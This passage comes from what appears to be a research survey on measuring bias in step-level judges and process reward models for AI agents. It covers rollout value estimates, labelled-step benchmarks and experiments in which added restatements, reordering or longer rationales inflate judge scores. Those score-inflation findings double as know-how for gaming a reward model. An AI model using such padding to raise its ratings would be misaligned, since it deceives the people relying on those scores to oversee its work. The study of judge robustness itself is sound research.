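In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured the error of small samples directly. Their State Value Estimation Benchmark (SVEB) contains partial solutions to problems in mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge, each with a reference value from 20 runs. Estimates from a single run missed the reference by 0.16 to 0.28 on average, depending on the subject, and estimates from three runs missed it by 0.08 to 0.13. At a success probability of p = 0.6, a single run misses by 0.48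 on average. The measured errors are smaller, probably because many of the partial solutions were almost certain to succeed or to fail, so repeated runs agreed. The references are noisy too, since 20 runs leave a standard error of 0.11 at p = 0.6.

Chen and colleagues also tested substitutes for rollouts that need less compute. One was a critic, a network that learns to predict value during training. The critics they trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, gave almost every partial solution to a problem the same value, close to the average success rate on that problem. Their own method, Hista, averages the results of existing rollouts that produced similar internal activations in the model. It was about as accurate as two new rollouts, and none of the substitutes was as accurate as three.

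For edited pairs, such substitutes could share the judge's bias, which is a worse problem than inaccuracy. They compute a value from the text or from the model's internal response to it, so a longer rationale could raise the estimate without changing anything the agent does afterward. Researchers would have to test the substitutes for the same bias they are studying in the judge.

### When editing a rationale changes the step's value

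Editing a step's rationale doesn't change the booking site, but it can change the step's true value because the agent usually rereads the rationale before its later actions. Suppose a rewriter shortens the hotel agent's rationale for the filter step and drops the remark that cheap rooms may be non-refundable. The agent may later pick a non-refundable room from a "special offers" banner without checking the terms, so the filter step's true value is lower even though its action is the same.

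*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) separates a step's direct effect, with all later actions held fixed, from its effect through later decisions. By that definition, an edited rationale has no direct effect, because the text changes nothing outside the agent's context. Its effect depends entirely on how closely the agent's later choices follow what it wrote earlier.

In at least one kind of agent, actions follow the written reasoning closely. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, studied a robot-control model that writes a short description of the scene and its next move before each burst of movement. On ten simulated tabletop tasks, they kept the instruction the same but swapped the objects named in the model's reasoning, so that "stove" might become "cream cheese box". The success rate fell by 20.8 percentage points. They also gave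 the robot a wrong instruction together with the reasoning it would have written for the right one. The success rate was 47.8 points higher than when the robot reasoned from the wrong instruction, but still 38.0 points below normal.

These edits were much harsher than those in a typical bias study. They changed which object the text was about throughout the episode, and the robot read the altered text before choosing its current movement. A bias study holds the current action fixed and may change only the length or tone of one rationale. The effect of such an edit on value should be smaller, but I would not assume it is zero.

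*Thought Branches* (2025) found contrary evidence when it edited language models' reasoning in scenarios where they might resort to blackmail or whistleblowing. Sentences written by hand or taken from other models had effects close to zero, and the models often ignored or quickly overrode them. Sentences the model itself generated at the same point changed its plans more often.

A rationale from an outside rewriter may therefore preserve a step's value only because the agent ignores it. That is convenient for the study, but the finding may not carry over to the longer rationales that the agent itself learns to write during training. Researchers could instead have the agent write several alternative rationales and use those as the edits. *Thought Anchors* (2025) notes that resampled sentences often repeat the original's content, so it also measures importance using only those that differ in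 meaning.

Researchers can address the problem by removing the rationale before the agent continues, defining value on the environment alone, or running the agent onward from both versions.

#### Removing the rationale

The judge sees the step with either a long or a short rationale, but a program deletes the rationale from the history given to the continuing agent. Both versions of the step therefore lead to the same state, so no rollouts are needed to prove that they have the same true value.

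The drawback is that this value is for a different agent, one that cannot see its own notes. If the hotel agent succeeds 60% of the time with its notes and 45% without them, a judge that correctly forecasts 0.60 for the agent in use will appear to overrate the step by 0.15. If the longer rationale helps the agent in use, the study will count a judge's higher rating for that help as bias.

Deleting an agent's rationales does not affect its later moves if the agent discards them anyway. In *ProAct*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent for the puzzle games 2048 and Sokoban that chooses each move from the current board, without the history, so editing one of its earlier rationales cannot change what it does next.

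#### Defining value on the environment alone

Value can also be defined as the chance that a fresh agent completes the task when given the task and the current environment but none of the history. The two versions again have the same value, because the edit did not change the environment.

This definition gives no credit to steps that only gather information. Reading a refund policy changes nothing in the retailer's systems, but it can determine whether the agent handles the next refund correctly. Canale and Soulis had language models propose one replacement action for each failed run. Replacements that made the agent read something it had skipped raised its success rate by 41.1 points, while those that redid the faulty operation raised it by 46.5. The comparison is rough because the two groups came from different mixes of tasks, but reading clearly helped a lot.

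*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) also separates the environment's state from what the agent observes. It leaves the environment unchanged, gives the agent a current, outdated or missing observation, and compares runs with and without a recovery step, such as querying the environment again. A value defined on the environment alone would be the same in all these conditions. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping the observations in the agent's context and removing only the text the agent wrote, but that amounts to removing the rationales.

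#### Running both versions

Running the agent onward from both versions measures the change in value for the agent actually in use. It is also expensive. With n runs per version, the 95% margin on the difference is about 1.96 × √(2p(1−p)/n). For a margin of 0.05 at p = 0.6:

n = 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × (1.96/0.05)² ≈ 740

That is 740 runs for each version, or nearly 1,500 for one edited step.

A study that needs only the average effect of an edit can spread these runs over many steps. Seven or eight runs per version on each of a hundred steps give the same margin of error for the average over those steps, although the estimate for any single step will be almost useless. If the effect varies and the researchers want to generalise beyond the steps they sampled, using more steps with fewer runs each also gives a more precise estimate. For example, if the effect on value has a standard deviation of 0.1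 across steps, 740 runs per version in total give a margin of about 0.054 with 100 steps and about 0.066 with 20.

The average is sometimes uninformative, because the same change can matter in one run and not in another. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) gives an example from a physics puzzle whose simulator can save and restore states. Removing a deflector made only one of two solutions fail, and shrinking the ball made only the other fail, because the two relied on different strategies. Similarly, dropping a condition from a rationale could do harm only in runs where the agent would not have remembered the condition anyway.

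The margin also limits how precisely the study can measure the judge's bias. If a longer rationale raises the rating by 0.10 and the value by 0.01, with a margin of 0.05 on the value, the bias lies between 0.04 and 0.14, before allowing for noise in the ratings. Detecting a bias of 0.03 would require a far larger experiment.

Both versions need fresh runs, even when the outcome of the original run is already known. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs from a randomly chosen step and had the agent repeat its original action there, it went on to succeed 27.7% of the time. Comparing new runs of an edited step with the original failure would have credited the edit with that recovery. They therefore treat restarts with the original action as a placebo and subtract their success rate from that of restarts with the edited step. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes the same problem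 in searching for the step that caused a failure. Rerunning an agent from an early, irrelevant step also gives it another chance at the later step that mattered, so the irrelevant step appears to have an effect.

Giving both versions the same random numbers can save runs, because the versions then differ only where the edit makes them differ. Mahale shows that this works less well as the two contexts diverge, and in simulations with vocabularies as large as a language model's, the usual way of sharing random numbers lost most of its benefit. Another method keeps more of the benefit but needs the probabilities from both versions at every word.

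Turning off random sampling does not by itself make the runs repeatable. Mahale cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 responses to one prompt, generated with random sampling off, came out in 80 different versions because the server's workload affected the arithmetic. With software that removed this dependence, all 1,000 were identical.

### What the labels got wrong in mathematics

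In mathematics, researchers have mostly used rollouts to label whether a step is correct, and much of what they call noise is the gap between a step's correctness and its value. Xie and colleagues used seven different models to continue solutions and compared hard estimates from eight runs with human labels. The two agreed on 61 to 67% of steps, depending on the model. A larger model did not reliably help. Labels from a 32-billion-parameter general model had an F1 of 0.55, compared with 0.70 for a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. They also found that more runs did not close the gap with human labels, as one would expect if the estimates were converging on something other than correctness.

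The errors depend on how hard the problem is for the continuing model. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *SCAN* that rollouts placed the first error too early mainly on problems the model could rarely solve, because it failed even when continuing from correct steps. Rollouts from a stronger model placed the error too late mainly on problems that model usually solved, because it repaired the mistake. The results in Zhang and colleagues fit this pattern. The PRM they trained on rollout labels scored higher than the one trained on human labels on grade-school problems (74.0 to 68.2) but lower on olympiad-level problems (19.8 to 44.3).

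Zhang and colleagues had a large language model check the same solutions, and kept a solution only if the model and the rollouts put the first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 samples remained. A PRM trained on these did much better than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on the language model's labels for the full set.

I think a study of judge bias should not filter out the steps on which a language model and the rollouts disagree, because those are the steps where a bias would show.

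Xie and colleagues corrected the labels in another way. A language model read each successful run, and if the run had explicitly revised the step in question, they counted the run as a failure for that step. This raised the F1 of the labels by 3 to 16 points for most of the models. The correction is sensible for judging whether a step was correct, but it is wrong for estimating the step's value, because a hotel agent that enters the wrong dates can still notice the mistake, fix it and book the room.

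Ding and colleagues instead divide a step's estimate by the model's success rate from the start of the problem and cap the result at 1. Sun and colleagues use a similar ratio and label a step correct if the ratio exceeds 0.5. The division reduces the influence of the model's general ability and treats both versions of an edited step alike. However, the cap can hide a real difference between the versions. If the model solves the problem 40% of the time from the start, and the two versions have values of 0.45 and 0.60, both score 1.

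Some of this work also reduces the computation that rollouts need. Labelling every step of a ten-step solution with eight runs per step takes 80 runs. Ding and colleagues cut computation to 6% of the usual amount, partly by labelling only failed solutions to problems that the model usually solves. Sun and colleagues cut it by 64% by searching for the first error instead of testing each step in turn, and by using more runs on harder problems. A bias study can't skip steps in this way because it needs the value of particular edited steps, but it can use more runs where the outcome is least certain.

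### Running agents onward

Xiong, Song and colleagues (*Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*, 2024) applied the method to agents that shop online, query databases and do simulated household chores. They scored each action by running the agent onward from it five times, then trained the agent to prefer an expert's action to its own when the expert's action scored higher. The trained agent averaged 69.4 across the tasks, compared with 66.4 for the best method that used only final outcomes.

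Five runs are enough for a useful training signal over thousands of examples, but not to establish the value of one action. At p = 0.6, the difference between two five-run estimates has a standard error of 0.31. In the database task, Xiong and colleagues treated a difference of 0.1 as evidence of a mistake, provided the whole run also scored lower. That task gives partial credit, so the standard error there may be somewhat smaller. They also kept the continuing agent fixed while they trained the other one, so as training went on, the scores measured how well the fixed agent would do, although a different agent was now taking the actions.

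Running the agent onward from a step many times requires an environment that researchers can reset. Shah's demonstrations use mock tools and leave out real tools with side effects. Canale and Soulis built their retailer so that a program could reconstruct any state exactly. Researchers can't reset a live booking site, because prices change, other people take the last room, and payments and emails are final. They therefore can't repeat the same booking 1,480 times to estimate the value of a rationale. Instead, they have to copy the site into a simulation and measure the agent's chance of success there.

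Running the agent onward is also slow. Yu and colleagues found that a small model with 4 billion parameters took 3 to 6 seconds to think and act once. If 20 steps remain and each takes 4.5 seconds, one run lasts a minute and a half, and 1,480 runs take 37 hours if done one after another. Canale and Soulis used small agents because continuing with a frontier model would have needed 10 to 100 times as much computing per edit.

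Yu and colleagues avoided the delay by letting a random player finish the game. In 2048, the random player could play more than 1,000 continuations in under 3 seconds. Training on the resulting values raised their agent's average score from 3,335 to 4,504, so the values evidently carried some information about good moves. But they estimate how good a position is for a player that moves at random, rather than for the agent.

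This substitute does not work for a bias study. A random player does not read rationales, so both versions of an edited step get the same value even if the edit would have affected the real agent. The substitute would also be of little use for the hotel task, because an agent that clicks at random will almost never complete a valid booking from any starting point.

### Studies that edit a step and run the agent again

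Several groups have edited agents' runs and continued them, mostly to find out what causes failures. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes methods that delete, replace or neutralise one event and compare the results. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) removes a single document from a search agent's results and replays the run from that point. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) estimates that reviewing an agent's tool calls in a simulated shop raised its success rate for several kinds of order handling.

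The experiment by Canale and Soulis comes closest to what a study of step ratings needs. Thirteen language models each examined 62 failed runs and replaced one action in each run. The agent then continued five times from each replacement. The best model's replacements raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo. In one run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email. Most of the models rewrote that email, and the agent then succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one in five with the original. Another model changed the amount of a refund one step earlier, and success fell from three in five to none.

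These pairs could be used to test a judge, since each contains two actions from the same position with a measured difference in value. A good judge should rate the corrected email higher and the altered refund lower. With five runs per version, only the large differences would be reliable.

None of these experiments edits a step's rationale while keeping its action, then compares the change in success with the change in a judge's rating. Trinh and colleagues edited only the reasoning, but the robot's actions changed with it, and no judge rated the steps. Shah's software can already edit an agent's history at a chosen step and run the agent onward repeatedly. Shah validated the method by redrawing actions in small artificial models with known answers, so its accuracy for edited rationales is still unknown.

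## Checking ratings against benchmarks of labelled steps

Measuring the value of one edited step can take well over a thousand runs of the agent. Reusing human labels takes less work, because once annotators have marked which steps in a set of runs were good, researchers can score any number of judges against those marks. But annotators answer a different question for each benchmark, and none of those questions is about a step's true value.

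### What the labels record

Suppose the hotel agent filters for free cancellation, types 13 and 14 March instead of 12 and 13, enters the guest's name correctly and pays. Four benchmarks have formats that would describe this run differently:

- *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) would give only the position of the first wrong step, which is the one with the dates.
- *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) would also give the type of error, here a conflict with something stated earlier.
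- *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) would pair the form with the wrong dates and the same form with the right ones, and mark the better action.
- AgentProcessBench, by Fan and colleagues, would mark the filter as helpful and the dates as harmful. It would also mark the guest's name and the payment as harmful, because they build on the wrong dates.

The first two contain only written reasoning, almost all of it mathematics. The other two contain agent actions.

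### Two benchmarks from mathematics

Zheng and colleagues collected 3,400 solutions that twelve language models had written to problems from grade-school to olympiad level. Annotators with doctoral-level training marked the earliest error in each solution or recorded that it had none. They did not label later steps because it is often unclear what would make those steps correct. If a solution finds x = 2 where x should be 3, the algebra that follows can be valid and still produce a wrong answer. The researchers kept a solution only if three of at most five annotators agreed. They discarded about 30%, so the benchmark has few steps that experts would dispute.

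A judge's score is its F1, the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on clean ones. A judge that is right on 95% of clean solutions and 20% of flawed ones scores 33%, although the arithmetic mean of the two accuracies is 57.5%.

In 2024, GPT-4o scored 61.9 and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 87.9. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 200 solutions from the two easier problem sets and gave it the reference solutions. Opus 5.5 located the first error exactly in 85 of 100 flawed solutions and passed 97 of 100 clean ones, an F1 of about 91. Without reference solutions, o1-mini had already scored 93.2 and 88.9 on those two sets, so scores on the easier problems no longer separate strong judges. Nine of Opus 5.5's fifteen misses were off by a single step, so some of them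 probably reflect disagreement about where an error begins.

Small trained judges have more room to improve. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 75.8 for a 14-billion-parameter judge. On grade-school problems, the judge passed 93.4% of error-free solutions but located the first error in only 62.3% of flawed ones.

Song and colleagues took correct solutions from PRM800K, a large set of mathematics steps with human labels, and had GPT-4o insert errors of a chosen type. The resulting benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels in nine categories. Eight categories are types of error, and the ninth consists of correct alternative solutions. Volunteers checked a tenth of the items and accepted over 92% of the edits.

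PRMBench is closer to a perturbation study than the other three, but some of its labels are unsuitable for one. It counts a redundant step as an error, although Song and colleagues say that redundancy does not affect correctness. A judge that rates value could reasonably leave its rating unchanged, but would lose marks. In the overconfidence category, the edited step is both wrong and confidently worded. If a judge approves it, the confident wording may have misled the judge, or the judge may simply have missed the error.

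In early 2025, the best models scored 68.8 on PRMBench, compared with 83.8 for people. The 14-billion-parameter judge from *GPRM* reached 74.6, but its training data included PRM800K, the source of PRMBench's solutions. For that reason, *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes all models trained on PRM800K from its PRMBench comparison.

### A better and a worse action from the same history

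Each of the nearly 1,000 items in ToolPRMBench contains the history of a run, a correct action, a plausible wrong one and a description of the tools. The judge has to pick the correct action. Li and colleagues made the pairs of actions in two ways. For some, they made a model follow a reference run, let it propose its own action at one step, and used the proposal as the wrong action if its tool or main arguments differed from the reference. For others, they let a model attempt the whole task, kept the failed runs, and had a language model find the first wrong step and write a correction.

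Neither method guarantees a valid label, because the other action in a pair may be just as good as the reference. Li and colleagues therefore had three language models vote on whether the reference was strictly better. They kept the pairs that all three approved, dropped those that all three rejected, and had people check some of the rest. On 100 randomly chosen pairs, people agreed with the models 96% of the time.

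Li and colleagues tested seventeen judges on a benchmark where guessing would score 50%. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 75.1% and GPT-5 scored 74.4%. PRMs trained for mathematics or web browsing scored between 49% and 53%, so skill at checking mathematics did not carry over to tool calls. A small judge that Li and colleagues had trained on other items from two of the four task sets scored highest, at 78.6%. On the other two sets, it averaged 79%, compared with 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

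On BFCL, a set of function-calling tasks, GPT-5 picked the correct action only 44.1% of the time, and the other two commercial models were also below 50%. One item suggests a reason for these strange results. The agent has to copy some files, and the copy tool works only within the current folder. The wrong action copies the files by their full paths, while the correct one changes folder first. A judge that looks for the action closest to the user's request will choose the wrong one.

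That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 was also one of the three models that voted on the labels and should agree with most of them. Many BFCL pairs may have entered on split votes, or GPT-5 may answer "is this action better than that one?" differently from "which of these is better?". Until people relabel these pairs by hand, a low score on them is weak evidence against a judge.

Scores on the benchmark predicted how useful a judge was. Li and colleagues had judges guide a choice among eight samples on two of the task sets. Judges with higher scores produced larger gains, and those scoring below 50% often made the results worse.

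A choice between two actions can't show leniency, but a bias towards a feature the correct actions share can still affect it. In the pairs with written corrections, for example, one language model wrote all the correct actions, so a judge biased towards that model's style would tend to choose correctly more often.

### Helpful, neutral or harmful

Of the four benchmarks, AgentProcessBench is the closest to what a step-value judge does. Fan and colleagues drew 200 tasks equally from four sources: HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts), GAIA (web research), BFCL (function calls) and τ²-Bench (customer service). Five models attempted each task, producing 1,000 trajectories with 8,509 steps in total.

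Annotators gave each step +1, 0 or −1. A +1 step is correct and clearly advances the task. A 0 step is reasonable but makes little difference, such as opening a valid link that turns out to be dead. A −1 step is wrong or counterproductive, such as misreading a tool's output or repeating a failed action with nothing changed.

Two people labelled each trajectory separately and agreed on 89.1% of steps. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.767, meaning that they covered about 77% of the gap between chance agreement and perfect agreement. These figures imply that they would have agreed on about 53% of steps by chance, because a single label was used for most steps. The annotators settled their differences by discussion.

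Fan and colleagues tested twenty judges. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning turned on, matched 81.6% of the step labels, averaged over the four sources, and identified the first harmful step, or correctly found none, in 65.8% of trajectories. GPT-5.2-Chat scored 74.8% and 61.1% on the same measures, and the best open model, a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, scored 68.5% and 52.0%. The weakest judge matched 35.3% of the labels. Accuracy at finding the first harmful step fell by 11 to 22 points on the longest quarter of trajectories.

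*CatchBench* (2026) tests a related task, in which judges have to name the decisive mistake in each failed run. Even newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, missed it in about half of the runs.

### The lean towards positive labels

Most of these judges approve too many steps. On PRMBench, the trained judge ReasonEval-7B classified 95.5% of good steps correctly but only 21.2% of bad ones. GPT-4o showed a smaller bias in the same direction, with 82.9% of good steps and 58.2% of bad ones classified correctly. Skywork-7B was one exception, classifying 30.1% of good steps and 79.7% of bad ones correctly.

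In AgentProcessBench, Fan and colleagues found two judges too generous, and the weaker one leaned further towards +1 (helpful). Overall accuracy can hide this bias because most steps deserve a +1. According to the benchmark's label statistics, roughly 77% of the BFCL steps are helpful, so a judge that called every one of them helpful would beat GPT-5.2, which scored 71.6%, and most of the other judges.

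Judges had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they often labelled +1. Fan and colleagues point out that the value of such a step may only become clear later, for instance when the agent does or doesn't use a document it has retrieved. Judges also had difficulty telling neutral steps from errors. A third search by the hotel agent could be reasonable exploration (0), a pointless repeat (−1) or part of a thorough search that the task requires (+1). Neutral steps make up only about 3% to 10% of all steps, depending on the task source and whether the run succeeded, so a judge could mislabel nearly all of them without losing much accuracy.

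### How good a yardstick the labels are

Under AgentProcessBench's error-propagation rule, a harmful step is labelled −1, and so is every later step that depends on the error, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. In the hotel run, entering the guest's name is therefore labelled −1, although the action itself is correct.

Whether that label is fair depends on what the judge is rating. The hasty agent has an 18% chance of success after typing the wrong dates and about the same chance after entering the name. A low rating for the name step is right if the judge is rating value after the step, but wrong if it is rating progress, which is zero. The careful agent would still succeed 81% of the time, so the label is wrong for that agent on either reading.

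Fan and colleagues explained the rule in the judges' prompt, so the scores are fair to the judges they tested. A judge asked only "did this action help?" would be marked wrong for answering that question correctly.

They also tested whether the rule helps choose the best of eight attempts at a GAIA task. With DeepSeek-V3.2 in reasoning mode as the judge, applying the rule raised accuracy from 50.9% to 64.2%. With Gemini 3 Flash, accuracy rose from 52.8% to 58.5%, and with DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning it fell from 52.8% to 49.1%. These percentages all fit a set of 53 tasks, so the changes would be seven, three and two tasks respectively. Even a clear improvement would show only that the rule helps choose among whole runs, not that each label describes its own step.

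Some failures have no wrong step to label. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed customer-service runs and found a step that put the goal out of reach in only 66 of them. In the rest, the agent had left the task unfinished, and by convention the label marks the point where it stopped. In three sets of runs where such failures were common, a rule that always picked the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time.

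On one of these sets, with 34 runs, a language model judge scored 41%. When Naagarajan and Streif told it the labelling convention, it scored 85%, so much of its apparent weakness came from applying a different definition of the label. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a related reason why its training method helped less on AgentProcessBench than on ProcessBench: agents often fail because of missing actions or insufficient evidence, even when no step is clearly invalid.

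AgentProcessBench's annotators also saw labels from three language models, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while they worked, which may have influenced their own labels. Fan and colleagues reply that the final labels matched those models only 66.9% to 72.1% of the time. This rules out wholesale copying, but annotators could still have followed the models on the steps they found hard, where a judge's bias would matter most.

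The other check is more informative. A separate group relabelled 100 trajectories without seeing any model's labels, and agreed with the original labels on 84.06% of steps. That is five percentage points below the agreement between the original annotators, so the models probably had only a modest influence on them. The scores also show no obvious favouritism, since the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was not one of the three models.

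None of these checks would detect a bias that people share with the judges. Annotators read the agent's messages as well as its actions. If a long, careful explanation makes them more generous, a judge with the same bias will agree with their labels more often and score better on the benchmark.

### Why accuracy on unedited steps cannot reveal bias

Even perfect labels would not be enough to find a bias. Suppose two judges each accept or reject 200 steps. Half of the steps are good and half are bad, and half of each kind have long rationales. The table gives the number of steps each judge accepts in this invented example.

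| Steps | Number | Judge A accepts | Judge B accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, long rationale | 50 | 40 | 48 |
| Good, short rationale | 50 | 40 | 32 |
| Bad, long rationale | 50 | 10 | 18 |
| Bad, short rationale | 50 | 10 | 2 |
| **Correct verdicts** | **200** | **160** | **160** |

Both judges are right 80% of the time. Each accepts 80 good steps and 20 bad ones, so separate scores for good and bad steps wouldn't distinguish them either. But judge A accepts 50 steps with long rationales and 50 with short ones, while judge B accepts 66 with long rationales and 34 with short ones.

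A biased judge can even score higher on a benchmark than an unbiased one. Suppose that 80 of the 100 good steps have long rationales and 80 of the 100 bad ones have short rationales. If the judges accept each kind of step at the same rates as before, judge A still rates 160 of the 200 steps correctly, while judge B rates 179 correctly, so anyone choosing by benchmark score would pick B.

Splitting the results by length, as the table does, can suggest a length bias but not establish it, because even among steps marked +1, those with long rationales may really be better. To test for the bias, researchers still have to edit the steps, as PRM-BiasBench does for mathematical reasoning.

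### Crossing labels with edits

The two methods work best together. Researchers take steps labelled good and steps labelled bad, and make two versions of each, for example with a short rationale and a long one. The judge rates all of them, which gives four average ratings. Two invented judges show what can be learned from these:

| Judge and rationale | Good steps | Bad steps | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
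| Judge C, short | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Judge C, long | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Judge D, short | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Judge D, long | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

From these ratings, researchers calculate two quantities:

general rise = (shift for good steps + shift for bad steps) / 2

change in gap = shift for good steps − shift for bad steps

Both judges have a general rise of 0.10, so a study that reported only the average rating shift would make them look equally biased. The change in gap is 0 for judge C and −0.10 for judge D. If an agent learns to write long rationales for every step, judge C will still separate good steps from bad ones as well as before, but judge D's gap will shrink by a quarter.

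The false positive rate does not distinguish the two problems. If a developer accepts every step rated above 0.35, the average bad step now passes with either judge. Raising the cut-off by 0.10 would fix this for judge C but would not fully fix it for judge D. Ratings of individual steps scatter around the averages, so the smaller gap between judge D's averages for good and bad steps makes the ratings overlap more.

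A rating scale's upper limit can make a judge seem less able to tell good steps from bad ones. If lengthening steps raises their ratings, good steps already near the limit can hardly rise while bad steps still can, so the gap shrinks even if the judge ranks the steps exactly as before. Researchers can check for this by calculating how often a randomly chosen good step gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one, first among the short versions and then among the long ones. This figure depends only on the order of the ratings, so it stays the same if the limit only narrows the gaps between them.

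AgentProcessBench can supply the steps if researchers use it carefully. The first harmful step in each trajectory is a safer example of a bad step than later ones, which may be labelled harmful only because of the error-propagation rule. Researchers could leave out neutral steps or analyse them separately. The labels also have to remain true after researchers edit the steps.

An advantage of ToolPRMBench is that the good and bad actions in each pair share a history. In AgentProcessBench, harmful steps may come later in a run or from harder tasks, and a judge may respond more to length on those steps for reasons unrelated to whether the step was good. With pairs, researchers can attach the same short or long rationale to both actions, provided the text suits both. They can also give the wrong action a long rationale and the right action a short one, then ask the judge to choose. The increase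 in wrong choices, compared with when both rationales are short, indicates how often length outweighs the difference between the actions.

The change in gap is harder to measure than the general rise. The general rise is the average of the shifts for good and bad steps, and the change in gap is the difference between them. If there are equal numbers of good and bad steps and the shifts are equally variable, the margin of error is twice as large for the difference as for the average. If 100 steps are enough to measure the general rise to within 0.03, measuring the change in gap as precisely takes 400.

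## Edits to steps of mathematical reasoning

The largest experiments that edit reasoning steps use mathematics, where a program can check the final answer and an extra line of working has no side effects. Most of the judges are PRMs. The researchers usually combine the step scores into one score for the whole solution and track that, so the results are only indirect evidence of how judges rate single agent actions.

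### Added steps, new orders and confident words

Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, had a language model write 5,000 solutions to 1,000 problems, ranging from grade-school to competition level. To get enough wrong solutions, they had the same model insert a plausible error midway through half of the solutions and carry it through to a wrong answer. They dropped solutions that a program couldn't read or that an edit had spoiled, which left 4,687.

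They edited the solutions in three ways:

- They added steps that only restate earlier ones, such as "To summarise the progress so far, both a and b are computed."
- They changed the order of the steps, as long as no step used a quantity before another step defined it.
- They began each step with a confident word or phrase, such as "Clearly," or "By definition,".

None of these edits should change the final answer or damage the argument. Three annotators checked 500 edited solutions without knowing the PRMs' scores or which edit had been made. They found the reasoning still sound in 98.9% of solutions with confidence words, 96.4% of those with restatements and 88.7% of those that were reordered. Nobody read most of the other edited solutions, so up to about one in nine of the reordered ones may contain a real fault. A good judge should give those lower scores.

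Two of the three versions of the reordering moved the step that the PRM had scored highest to the front or the back. Ordinary changes of order may therefore matter less than these results suggest.

Shihab and colleagues tested five PRMs and scored each solution by the mean of its step scores. For comparison, they prompted a small general model, Llama-3-8B, to grade each whole solution as 1 or 0.

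### Score inflation and loss of correlation

Write S for a solution's score before an edit, S′ for its score afterwards, and Y for correctness, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. Shihab and colleagues measure score inflation in two forms, and separately measure how far the score stops tracking correctness:

- mean score inflation = average of (S′ − S)
- inflation rate = share of solutions for which S′ > 1.1 × S
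- loss of correlation = ρ(S, Y) − ρ(S′, Y)

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation. An edit that adds 0.1 to every score inflates the scores without weakening the correlation. An edit that raises some scores and lowers others, regardless of correctness, can weaken the correlation while leaving the mean unchanged.

In the table, each cell gives the loss of correlation followed by the inflation rate. A negative loss means that the correlation rose.

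| Judge | Correlation before edits | Added restatements | New order | Confidence words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128; 22.4% | 0.152; 32.8% | 0.011; 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089; 47.6% | 0.035; 21.5% | 0.015; 13.9% |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048; 11.8% | 0.115; 30.2% | 0.020; 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 0.093; 38.8% | 0.049; 15.1% | 0.010; 8.1% |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | −0.059; 1.9% | −0.014; 1.4% | 0.002; 2.8% |
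| Llama-3-8B, prompted | 0.340 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.006 |

A judge whose scores are inflated more often does not necessarily lose more of its correlation with correctness. Restatements inflated Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's scores more than twice as often as Math-Shepherd's, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM lost a fifth of its correlation while Math-Shepherd lost a third. Reordering cut Math-Shepherd's correlation by 40%. RLHFlow's scores had almost no correlation with correctness before the edits, so its apparent robustness means little.

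Confidence words had little effect. No PRM's correlation fell by more than 0.020, and Math-Shepherd's mean score fell by 0.003. The prompted Llama model looks the steadiest, partly because it could only output 1 or 0, which hides small shifts.

As a control, Shihab and colleagues inserted neutral filler in place of restatements. The filler lowered Math-Shepherd's correlation by 0.012, compared with 0.128 for restatements, so extra text alone can't explain the larger drop. They report this control only for Math-Shepherd and only for correlation, so there is no comparable control for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's 47.6%.

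### How extra steps raise an average

Suppose a solution has k steps with a mean score of r, and someone inserts m steps with a mean score of q. If the original steps keep their scores, the new mean is

S′ = (k × r + m × q) / (k + m)

Subtracting the old mean, r, gives

change = m/(k + m) × (q − r)

With k = 5, m = 3, r = 0.70 and q = 0.90, the score rises by 3/8 × 0.20 = 0.075, from 0.70 to 0.775. This 10.7% increase is just enough to count as inflated. Adding the same three steps to a twelve-step solution would raise its score by only 0.04. This fits the finding that restatements did more damage on grade-school problems, which have shorter solutions.

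If the inserted steps score below the mean, the formula gives a fall. Math-Shepherd's mean score did fall, by 0.027, when restatements were added.

The derivation assumes that inserted steps do not change the scores of later ones. This is doubtful, because a PRM takes all the earlier steps as input when it scores a step. If the scores of the five original steps fall by an average of d, the change becomes 0.075 − 0.625 × d, so an average fall of 0.12 would cancel the gain.

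Averaging step scores can inflate a solution's score even when every step score is right. A PRM that scores correctness should rate a restatement of a true result highly. Take a flawed solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, for a mean of 0.50. Adding three accurate restatements before the error, each scored 0.9, raises the mean to 0.65. The flawed solution then scores higher than an unpadded correct one with a mean of 0.60.

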